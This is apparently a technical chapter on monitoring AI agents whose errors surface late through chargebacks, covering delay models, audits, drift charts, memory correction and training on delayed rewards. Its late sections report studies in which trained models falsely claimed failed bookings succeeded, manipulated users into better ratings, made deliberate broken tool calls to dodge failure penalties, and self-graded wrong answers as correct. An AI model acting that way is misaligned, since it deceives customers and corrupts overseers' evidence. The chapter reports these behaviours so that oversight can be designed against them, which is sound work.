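The day-30 interval of 0.7% to 1.3% doesn't contain the true rate, because it allows for chance but not for a wrong curve. The 40 disputes fit a rate of 1.0% with F = 0.4 and a rate of 1.6% with F = 0.25 equally well, so the company can't tell which is right from that count alone. It can notice the problem later if the estimates for one cohort keep climbing as the cohort ages, because they should move up and down if the curve is right. It can then draw a new curve from the agent's own purchases, though the first complete one takes about four months.

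Delays differ between groups of customers. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines purchases and refunds on the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where users with high refund rates also asked for refunds sooner on average. If a shop gains many such customers, both p and F change, and a curve drawn from its old customers would overstate the new refund rate.

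### What silence means, and Chapelle's model

As an action gets older without a dispute, it becomes less likely that one will come. The chance that a purchase will be disputed, but only after age t, is p(1 − F). The chance that it has no dispute by age t is 1 − pF. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a purchase without a dispute so far will still get one:

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

With p = 1.0% and F = 0.4, this is about 0.6%, so a program that labels every undisputed purchase "good" on day 30 will be wrong about 60 of the 9,960. When F reaches 0.9, the figure falls to 0.1%.

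Online advertisers had this problem long before AI agents. They pay for ads that lead to purchases, but a purchase can come up to a month after the ad. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle estimated the chance of a purchase and the length of the delay together. Applied to disputes, the model's likelihood, which measures how well a set of rates and delays fits the data, is

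L = ∏ pᵢ h(dᵢ) × ∏ [1 − pᵢ H(aᵢ)].

The left product covers actions that customers have disputed, and the right product covers all the others. Here pᵢ is the chance that action i ever leads to a dispute, dᵢ is the delay before the dispute, and aᵢ is the current age of an undisputed action. H is the arrival curve and h is its slope, the rate at which disputes arrive at each age. The term 1 − pH includes both actions that customers will never dispute and actions they will dispute later, so we can fit the model without knowing which are which.

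If every action has the same p and the same age, and H is known, the value of p that maximizes L is D / (nF). Chapelle's model lets both the rate and the delay depend on the details of each case. A company could use it to give expensive purchases a different curve from cheap ones.

Chapelle assumed exponential delays, in which the chance that a pending purchase arrives tomorrow never changes. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) write in *Display advertising* that the model is also slow to fit, and they propose fitting a simple model that ignores delay and then correcting its bias. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates the distribution of delays from the data instead of assuming it is exponential. That would probably suit disputes better, since many customers check their purchases only when a statement arrives. Luo and colleagues describe later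 methods that give late-arriving cases extra weight or combine a short waiting period with later corrections.

Luo and colleagues account for refunds by predicting purchases that customers keep, so a late purchase raises the count and a late refund lowers it. Chapelle's model can't represent this because it assumes that an event can't be undone. A company that uses Chapelle's model for disputes should therefore count disputes filed, not disputes lost, since a bank can drop a case or a shop can win it.

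### From disputes to errors

Disputes are noisy evidence of errors, so the company has to correct for that too. Suppose customers dispute a share s of the agent's real errors and a share f of its correct purchases. If e is the agent's true error rate, the eventual dispute rate q is

q = s·e + f·(1 − e), so e = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here q is the 1.0% dispute rate, already corrected for delay. With s = 30% and f = 0.4%, the error rate is 0.6 / 29.6, or about 2.0%. Out of 10,000 purchases, the agent got about 203 wrong. Customers disputed about 61 of those and about 39 correct ones.

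Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' work.

The correction magnifies any mistake in its inputs. Even if s and f are right, the 0.7% to 1.3% interval for q becomes 1.0% to 3.0% for e. If f is 0.6% rather than 0.4%, the estimated error rate drops from 2.0% to 1.4%. If the company's figure for f is higher than the dispute rate, the formula gives a negative error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reported negative values for three of four corrected rates, and one of its false-alarm rates came from only three labeled examples.

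The formula can't correct an error rate estimated from a signal that never goes off. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. When the observed error rate is zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the check's sensitivity. The same problem arises if chargebacks are the signal and the agent pays by instant transfer, because it then gets no chargebacks.

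### Random audits

To find s and f, the company has to know which purchases were really errors. It can choose some purchases at random, without telling the agent which, and have a person compare each one with the customer's request and with the store's and card issuer's records.

An audit of 1,000 random purchases would find about 20 errors. That gives a direct estimate of the error rate, 2.0%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%, and the company doesn't have to wait for disputes. The audit would give a poor estimate of s, though, because customers would dispute only about six of the 20 errors, so s could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

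Once all the disputes are in, the company can improve its estimates by checking all 100 disputed purchases and a random 1,000 of the 9,900 undisputed ones. With the rates above, auditors would find 61 errors among the disputed purchases and about 14 in the undisputed sample, which implies about 140 among all 9,900 undisputed purchases. The estimate of s is then 61 / 201, or 30%, and the estimate of f is 39 out of about 9,800, or 0.4%. The estimate of f is now fairly precise, but s could still be between roughly 22% and 47%.

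By then the company already knows the March error rate from the audit, so the correction adds nothing for March. It becomes useful when the company applies the same s and f to later months, but it can also fail then. Suppose the agent starts choosing sellers that charge two dollars more than necessary, in another 2% of purchases, and no customer notices. The true error rate doubles to 4%, but the dispute rate stays at 1.0% and the formula still returns 2.0%. Only a continuing audit would reveal the change.

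Even a small audit helps when labels are slow. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyzes programs that learn from labels that arrive late or never. Checking B randomly chosen cases immediately adds B to the effective number of labeled cases, provided the program knows how delays and outcomes are related.

Auditors should check some cases at random as well as those that look suspicious. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), insurers who investigate only the claims they already suspect can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and selecting some claims at random avoids this. The company can still check a larger share of large purchases. It might check every purchase above $500 and a random 2% of the rest, as long as it counts each purchase in the 2% sample 50 times when it calculates the error rate.

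People also miss errors. In the coffee study, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective, and the other marked nine, eight of which were among the 15. They disagreed on eight conversations, and seven of those contained a real defect that one of them had missed. Checking whether a refund reached an account is easier than judging a conversation, but deciding whether a jacket matches "something warm for hiking" may not be.

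### Actions that never happened

If the agent or a safety filter blocks a purchase, nobody can dispute it, so the company never learns whether blocking it was right. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a fraud check for mobile payments that let 7,612 suspicious transactions through and blocked 4,862. Twelve of those it let through led to chargebacks, and the paper reports 12 / 7,612, or 0.16%, as the false negative rate. But a false negative rate is the share of all frauds that a check misses, so it depends on how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. The check missed 0.25% of frauds if all of the blocked payments were fraudulent, and 11% if only 100 were.

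Some fraud systems estimate missing outcomes from similar cases. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. The system, which was tested on Coinbase payment data, uses the outcomes of payments rated 3, which it allowed, to decide when to release some payments rated 4. This works only if the two groups resemble each other. Lenders have long made a similar guess about applicants they rejected, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites research that found it valid only under narrow conditions.

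The company could instead let a small random share of blocked purchases through. Suppose its filter blocks 200 purchases a month, and it releases 20 of them at random. If five of those are errors, then about 50 of the 200 were errors and about 150 were good purchases. With only 20 cases, the true number of errors could be anywhere from about 20 to 95. The company should do this only where a mistake costs little and can be reversed, such as a purchase with free returns. It learns nothing about the kinds of purchase it never releases.

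Without such a test, a company can make its agent look better by tightening the filter. Disputes will fall, but the number of good purchases may fall too. Any report on the agent should therefore include the share of blocked purchases alongside the dispute rate.

### A running total of unmatched items

*Drift* is a lasting change in how often the agent's record and the independent evidence disagree. Daily reconciliation gives an early measure of it in the number of unmatched items. A single day with five such items may be chance, but a month of slightly bad days probably isn't. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds up small excesses, now called the cumulative-sum chart or CUSUM. For a count xᵢ on day i,

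Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k),

and the chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k lies between the normal level and the level worth detecting. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month doesn't hide a bad week that follows it.

Suppose the company normally has two unmatched items a day among about 333 purchases and wants to detect a rise to four. It sets k = 3 and h = 7. The rate doubles on day 7.

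| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched items | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 12, the sixth day at the higher rate. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The averages below assume that items arise independently.

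| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from two to four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 days | 4 days |
| 6 | 14 months | 6 days |
| 7 | 2.4 years | 7 days |
| 8 | 5.3 years | 8 days |

Each step up in the threshold delays detection by one day and more than doubles the time between false alarms. A threshold of 4 would therefore be a poor choice unless errors were very harmful.

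The company would detect the same change much later from disputes. Suppose the two extra items a day are real errors and customers dispute 30% of them. That eventually adds 0.6 disputes a day to the usual 3.3. If the new disputes follow the arrival curve from past purchases, only about four come in during the first 30 days, on top of the 100 the company already expects. The excess reaches twice the normal variation in the total after about 110 days. The chart shows the change in about a week, plus the day or two that the company waits before it calls a missing item unmatched.

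Unmatched items are often not independent. If the bank's file arrives incomplete, 30 items can go unmatched in one morning, and the chart raises an alarm over a single fault. When items clearly share a cause, it helps to count them as one. The allowance should also grow with the day's volume (here 0.9% of purchases), or the chart will raise an alarm every December when purchases rise.

Repeated testing can produce many more false alarms than people expect. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) followed a common industry practice and ran a standard test at the 5% level on recent data each time a new result arrived. This raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because the 5% applies to a single test and each stream was tested many times. A CUSUM chart will also raise a false alarm eventually, but its threshold determines how often. Li instead used a method that limits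 the chance of ever raising one. Li also tested a relative of CUSUM that kept false alarms rare but detected one real change only 8% of the time, so a chart's theoretical performance may not carry over to messier data.

Some companies monitor the agent's inputs because these are available immediately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every artificial change that affected the transactions' features but missed changes that affected only their outcomes. A chart of unmatched items can catch some of the changes they miss, but not errors that appear identically in both records.

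### Finding out what changed

An alarm on the chart could come from a change in the agent, but four other causes can produce the same rise.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Replay saved tasks with saved tool responses | The agent acts or reports differently more often than it normally varies |
| The tools | Have ordinary code make test purchases whose correct result is known | Responses no longer match effects |
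| The independent source | Download the records for an old week and reconcile it again | Differences appear that weren't there before |
| The mix of tasks | Calculate a separate rate for each kind of task | The overall rate rose, but the separate rates didn't |
| The reporting delay | Check the extra items again a week later | Most of them now match |

A change in the mix of tasks can cause the whole rise. Suppose 0.4% of simple purchases and 2.4% of purchases split over several stores go unmatched. If one purchase in ten is split, the overall rate is 0.6%, or two items a day. If the share of split purchases rises to four in ten, the overall rate doubles to 1.2%, although the agent handles each kind as well as before. The company may still want to improve how the agent handles split purchases, but rolling back last week's update would not lower the rate.

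For the replay, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of saved requests for which two versions of a system choose different types of outcome, such as when one answers and the other passes the case to a person. It recommends using new requests as well as a fixed set. This measure misses a change from an $80 refund to an $8 refund, since both are refunds, so the company should also compare amounts.

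Language models can give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated tests. If an agent varied that much, 1,000 replayed tasks would produce 28 to 70 differences without any update. The company should therefore replay the tasks several times while the agent is working well, to measure how much its results normally vary. It can't rely on the model's name to rule out an update, because providers can change the model behind a name. The same paper cites tests of ChatGPT-5 run two months apart under the same name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

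When the independent evidence is a grader's opinion, the grader can drift too. To detect this, Li has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Because the examples never change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method identified the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, which also made the monitored system look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. It does so whenever the alarms for the fixed examples and the monitored system come close together, so it can miss an agent that gets worse at the same time as the grader changes.

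If customers have disputed 20 of April's purchases by day 30, compared with 40 of March's, the agent may have improved or customers may be disputing more slowly. Telling which from dispute data requires waiting to see how many more of April's purchases are disputed. A random audit can settle the question sooner because it doesn't depend on when customers complain.

### Tests on deployed agents

Few public studies test drift detection on AI agents in real use. The most detailed is in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which followed Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings for problems such as long pauses, interruptions and frozen video.

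The agent probably improved over the period, although its average score hardly changed. A new reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Scores from the first reviewer, who worked throughout, also rose. The change in the agent could be separated from the change in reviewers only because both reviewers had scored the same batches.

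Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. The interview tickets came from job candidates rather than reviewers, so they are useful independent evidence. But referrals brought in 79% of applicants for April's job postings and 44% for August's, so some of the improvement may come from a change in who used the agent.

Zara's scores also changed between the updates its engineers logged. From the size of these changes, Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, an evaluation can no longer rule out a change as large as the biggest one they saw after an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. It is still useful to compare it with the time chargeback disputes take, because the agent that made a cohort's purchases may behave differently by the time the disputes are complete.

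Most other tests address a different problem or use simulated drift. *CURA* (2026) applies a cumulative-sum alarm to agents that operate a computer. The alarm caught 42.3% of failing runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off falsely in 6.6% of successful ones. It detects failure within a single run, not gradual change over weeks. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a monitor that flagged all seven agents with drift and none of the ten without, but both the agents and the drift were simulated.

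None of these studies compares alarms from daily reconciliation with the chargebacks that came later. A company with a year of bank statements, agent logs and dispute records could make that comparison by running the chart on those records and checking whether purchases made around each alarm were later disputed more often.

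## Correcting the agent's record, memory and training

A team that finds an error in its agent's record can correct the history the agent reads while it works, the memory it carries into later tasks, or the model, through training. These corrections take effect at different speeds. *Correction lag*, a term from *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), is the time between feedback and changed behavior. Two systems can end up equally accurate even if one repeated the old mistake for much longer.

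### A wrong entry in a running task

Pakhomov and colleagues tested how an agent's history should describe an error that still exists in the world. They froze 319 grid-filling tasks about two-thirds of the way through, after an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in the grid, changed only the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They measured *recovery*, the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

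| What the history contained | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original entries, including the wrong one | 50.1% |
| The original entries and a note with no information | 50.6% |
| The original entries and a true note that named the error, gave the right value and warned that the grid was still wrong | 65.8% |
| A rewritten entry in which the agent had already set the right value | 43.7% |

The true note and the rewritten entry both showed the model the right value, but the note improved results and the rewritten entry made them worse. The model may have skipped a square because its history marked it as done, but that would explain only part of the harm, since 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost were on squares the rewritten entry did not mention. Of the 15.2 points gained with the note, 11.6 came from the square it named.

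A second experiment changed the database as well as the history. In 65 tasks from the simulated everyday apps, the researchers stopped the agent after its first successful database write. They then kept or undid the write, and showed the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
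|---|---|---|
| Write missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Write present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A false success receipt lowered the score by 17 points, and a false failure receipt lowered it by 10. When the original write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. In the shoe shop, that could mean a second $80 refund. In six of the eight models tested, the receipt's effect clearly depended on the state of the database.

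Factors other than truth may have contributed to the experiments' results. In the grid tasks, the note arrived as a message from the user, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own work. The note also left the error visible and implied that work remained. Testing a false note and a truthful rewritten entry would help separate these factors. In the app tasks, the failure receipt stated that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary confirmation, so the wording may account for some of the duplicates. The step limit also cut off 71% of the grid runs, though the gap in results between the note and the rewritten entry was already present after six steps.

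### Keeping the error and adding a correction

These results support the bookkeepers' rule of keeping a wrong entry and adding a correction. If the agent recorded a $60 refund to Khan and the bank confirms that the transfer failed, a bookkeeper adds a dated entry reversing the $60. The books then show both that the shop owes Khan $60 and that it once believed the refund had gone through.

Follow-up experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a correction should include the right value. A note that gave only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, but a note that only flagged the error had no detectable benefit. A chargeback is more like the second note, since it shows that a transaction is disputed but not what the agent should have done. The shop should therefore look up the facts before adding anything to the agent's history.

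Rewriting the history did not clearly help after the researchers had corrected the grid. GPT-5.5 did 5.5 points worse with the rewritten history, and Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 2.2 points could be chance. This supports keeping the original entry. It also counts against the idea that models simply do better with a more accurate history, because the rewritten history was the accurate one.

A correction needs both the date an event happened and the date it was discovered. For example, the bank might return the $80 refund on day 20 and the shop might find out on day 22. Database engineers distinguish *valid time*, when a fact was true in the world, from *transaction time*, when the database contained it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps for each entry in an agent's memory, a start and an end for each kind of time.

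| Entry | Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund on its way | Day 0 | Open | Day 0 | Day 22 |
| B | Refund on its way | Day 0 | Day 20 | Day 22 | Still current |
| C | Refund failed, $80 owed | Day 20 | Open | Day 22 | Still current |

Entry C shows what was true on day 21, and entry A shows what the shop believed then. If the agent told the customer on day 21 that the refund was on its way, the statement was false but the record supported it. An overseer who had only the date of the failure might wrongly count this as an unsupported report.

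Entry A must stay open-ended. If the software changed it to end on day 20, nobody could later see that the shop still believed it on day 21. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that keeps the old version, marks it as replaced and adds a new one.

Some memory systems can't correctly date events that are reported late. In *LEDGER* (2026), a fact's valid time starts when someone states it, so a failure reported on day 22 would appear to have happened that day, even if it happened earlier. Merging entries to save space can also destroy evidence. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes an early version of its system that merged similar entries as it stored them, and it answered questions about unchanging facts less well than ordinary document search. A shop that merged "refund requested" with "refund confirmed" would no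 longer know which one the agent had seen when it wrote to the customer.

### Small models that repeat a failed call

The full log can keep a failed call word for word, but the model may do better without seeing it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on simulated office tools. Each model's history contained a call that had just failed and its error message. Among four possible next actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the attempt.

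The models could sometimes use error messages, but the presence of the call mattered much more. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply still produced 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Replacing the call with a short description, such as "create_event, an argument was badly formatted", removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt and starting again was the worst method. It led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the standard history, because it gave the model the same input that had produced the error.

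This is compatible with the finding that larger models benefit from a true note beside the original error. The wrong calls in the grid tasks had gone through, while Gumaan's had failed, so the models had different reasons to try again. Within model families, the larger models repeated themselves less, and nobody has yet run this test on models the size of GPT-5.5. A team could keep the exact call in its log and show a small model only a description of the failure. With a larger model, it should test both versions.

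### Memories the agent graded itself

Many agents save notes on finished tasks and look them up when they get a similar task. If an agent records a refund as a success on day 0, it may repeat the same procedure many times before the first dispute arrives.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers without seeing the solutions, and store both. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (The method for judging the true answers differed somewhat between models, so these figures are not a ranking.)

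Regrading the memories with a stronger model helped little. The correlation between Claude Haiku's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers and to 0.81 when the grader looked up outside evidence. GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same wrong answers as Haiku, so its grades added little independent evidence.

Wrong memories can also lead to new errors, which the agent may then store as successes. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with an error rate e = e₀ + κp, where p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, e₀ is the error rate when none are, and κ measures how much wrong memories affect new work. If the agent approves a share l of its wrong results and a share s of its correct ones, then p settles where

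p = e·l / (e·l + (1 − e)·s).

Suppose the agent gets 20% of tasks wrong without bad memories, approves 40% of its errors, and approves everything it gets right. Without feedback, 9.1% of its trusted memories would be wrong. With κ = 0.38, the value measured on an agent that writes database queries, the feedback raises that share to 11.4% but doesn't cause a collapse.

On a standard test of database queries, the agent scored 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with memories it had graded itself. It scored 56.9% when a separate check, which had no access to the answers, lowered the grades of suspicious memories. The check added 2.9 percentage points to the 1.6 gained from self-graded memory.

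A dispute can serve as such a check, but the shop has to consider how often disputes are justified. If demoting a bad memory brings a gain of g and demoting a good one brings a loss of h, demotion helps on average when the share of flagged memories that are bad exceeds h / (g + h). In the earlier example of the purchasing agent, 61 of 100 disputed purchases were errors. That share is high enough if g and h are equal, since the threshold is then 50%, but too low if h is twice g, which raises the threshold to 67%.

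### Lessons drawn from luck

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from an accurately recorded outcome, because good decisions sometimes fail by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with two tools for the same job, such as exporting sales records. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed because of a temporary error, and wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson and both tools' full success records and chose a tool.

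Across 11 models, sessions given this lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a continuing fault, so not every switch was a clear mistake. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

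Under the original instructions, the model had to explain why the run had failed, which presupposes a mistake. Asking it to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced how often it chose the worse tool to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the answer "nothing needs to change" reduced this to 3.1%, but hardly helped Mistral Large 4. The better tool remained better in every test, so the experiment can't show whether these instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

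Waiting for more evidence also limits the influence of chance. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) treats a lesson as reliable only after at least two conclusive trials in which it mostly held up, and it counts many failures as inconclusive. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure. Such counts need to be compared with the agent's usual success rate, because if an agent succeeds in 90% of tasks anyway, a useless lesson has an 81% chance of preceding two successes in a row. For refunds, the successes should also be old enough that most disputes would have arrived.

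### Connecting a late outcome to the right action

Training can carry a correction further than memory, because it changes the model's behavior in general. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program gives the model's actions numerical rewards and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. A dispute in week six can provide such a reward only if the shop can find the action it concerns. The log entry for each action should therefore contain:

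- the return number and the payment service's reference
- the exact version of the model
- everything the model had read when it acted
- the action it took and the probability it had given that action.

A program can then match the dispute to the refund and the refund to the model version, but it still has to identify which step was wrong. If the refund was correct but the agent told the customer too early that the money was on the card, penalizing the whole run would also discourage correct refunds. A person who compares the log with the bank's record can penalize only the message.

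Language models can do some of this work, but with the same risk of learning from luck. In *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026), a model rescores an agent's past supply-chain decisions once their consequences are known, and training uses the new scores. The paper's example is a cheap contract that looks good until tariffs are imposed months later. If nobody could have expected the tariffs, a low score would teach the agent to avoid a sensible contract. The reviewer should first judge the decision using only the information the agent had at the time, then record the outcome separately.

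The shop also has to decide when an outcome is settled. Chargebacks and provisional reversals aren't settled, because the other side can still contest them. In the earlier example, a purchase with no dispute after 90 days had a 0.1% chance of getting one later, so labeling it "good" would nearly always be right. But a tenth of all disputes would arrive after that, and they might be of a particular kind, such as complaints about furniture made to order. If the shop never went back to correct those labels, the model would never learn from these disputes.

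Training on a wrong label is harder to undo than a wrong ledger entry, which a later entry can reverse exactly. The shop can add the corrected case to a later round of training or retrain from an earlier version of the model. It may be less work to wait longer before labeling large payments and to accept provisional labels for small ones.

### Learning from an older version's actions

By the time outcomes settle, the shop may be using a different model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes coding software, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor keeps this cycle short partly so that nearly all the training data comes from the current version. At that pace, a company would release 576 versions during a 120-day dispute period.

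Older data can still be useful if the training program reweights it. For an action a that a model took after reading x, the weight is

w = (probability that the new version takes a after x) / (probability that the old version took a after x).

Suppose the old version checked the payment account before replying to a customer half the time, at random. In 1,000 cases, customers disputed 10 of the 500 where it checked and 30 of the 500 where it didn't, for an overall rate of 4%. The new version checks 90% of the time. Cases with a check get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and cases without one get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The expected dispute rate for the new version is

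(1.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) / 1,000 = 2.4%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Here, the 1,000 old cases give about as much precision as 610 new ones, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw². The loss can be far greater for long pieces of text, because the weight is the product of the probability ratios for every word or part of a word. If the new version is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 words, the weight is about 21,000, and a single case can dominate the result. Training programs therefore often cap the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biased.

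No weight can correct for an action the old version never took, or for a change in the world. If the payment service has since fixed its status page, the old dispute rates may no longer apply to either kind of case.

### Showing raters what happened next

Companies also train models on ratings that people usually give right after a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that most collections of such ratings capture short-term preferences. A customer who reads "the money is on your card" may give five stars that evening and regret the rating a week later if the money hasn't arrived.

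*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an immediate rating of a chatbot's answer is partly a prediction of what will happen, and that the chatbot can influence this prediction by sounding optimistic. In the paper's method, hindsight simulation, another model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

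The researchers trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all the features of the products. During training, both the shoppers and the raters were language models. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. They then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people. *True utility* was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

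| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The method avoids waiting months for real outcomes. However, each scenario was a single purchase with a clear requirement, and Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of events to need more elaborate simulations. People who didn't buy anything received no further information in the test, so their second rating could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

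### When training rewards silence

A shop might reward its agent for every refund that leads to no dispute. That would encourage the agent to make fewer errors, but also to discourage customers from complaining about them. In the earlier purchasing example, the error rate e is 2%, and customers dispute a share s = 30% of errors and 0.4% of correct actions, which comes to 0.99% of all actions. Halving e lowers this total to 0.70%, and halving s lowers it to 0.69%. Either change earns the agent practically the same reward, and discouraging complaints may be easier than avoiding errors. The agent could tell customers to wait 90 days before contacting their bank, make the refund terms hard to understand, or steer customers toward payment methods that have no chargebacks.

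*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for manipulating a person into giving better feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a simulated booking service. The booking tool returned an error that the simulated user could not see. When the model admitted the error, the user tended to give a bad rating. After training on these ratings, the model often claimed that the booking had worked. In other cases it questioned whether the user wanted to travel, citing, for example, the weather in New York.

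Late outcomes would help against the false claim, because the traveler would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but not with the discouraged traveler, who has no booking to complain about. The model in this experiment was small and its users were simulated, but Jackson and colleagues report comparable behavior from Composer, a model in commercial use. Cursor at first discarded cases with invalid tool calls from training, and Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both behaviors by changing how it calculated rewards, including by counting broken calls as failures.

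Removing bad examples from the training data afterwards is less reliable. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter out manipulative conversations, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. In a simulated therapy service, the model learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded it for this, even when they were just 2% of all users. A shop that tested such an agent on a few typical customers could easily miss the manipulation.

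Random audits provide a reward that doesn't depend on complaints. If the shop audits a share a of all actions and gives each error it finds a penalty of L / a, the expected penalty per action is

a × e × (L / a) = e × L.

The share s doesn't appear, so the agent gains nothing by keeping customers from disputing its actions. This works only if the agent can't predict which actions the shop will audit, and if auditors compare the customer's request with the bank's record rather than the agent's summary. The signal is also noisy, because auditing 2% of 10,000 actions at a 2% error rate finds only about four errors. The shop may therefore still want to train on disputes, after checking which ones are justified.

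The shop can also make complaining easier by having a separate program ask each customer after ten business days whether the money arrived and explain how to dispute the charge. The penalty for an error should be smaller when the agent reports it than when an auditor or customer finds it, or the agent will have a reason to hide errors. There should still be some penalty, or the agent could make errors freely as long as it reported them. Refusals, questions and abandoned requests need their own audits, because an agent that handles only easy refunds will have few disputes.

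## What overseers should do while agent and outcome may disagree

Overseers have to decide how much an agent may spend before they know how its recent actions turned out. They can start from the *exposure*, the expected loss that the agent has already caused but nobody has discovered. It is roughly

actions per day × value per action × error rate × days to detection.

Suppose a company's agent makes 500 purchases a day at $60 each, and 1% of them are errors that lose the full price, or $300 a day. If the company learns of errors only through disputes, after an average of 45 days, its exposure is $13,500, compared with $600 if it reconciles every purchase within two days. Faster detection lets the company fix a fault after about ten bad purchases instead of 225, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate.

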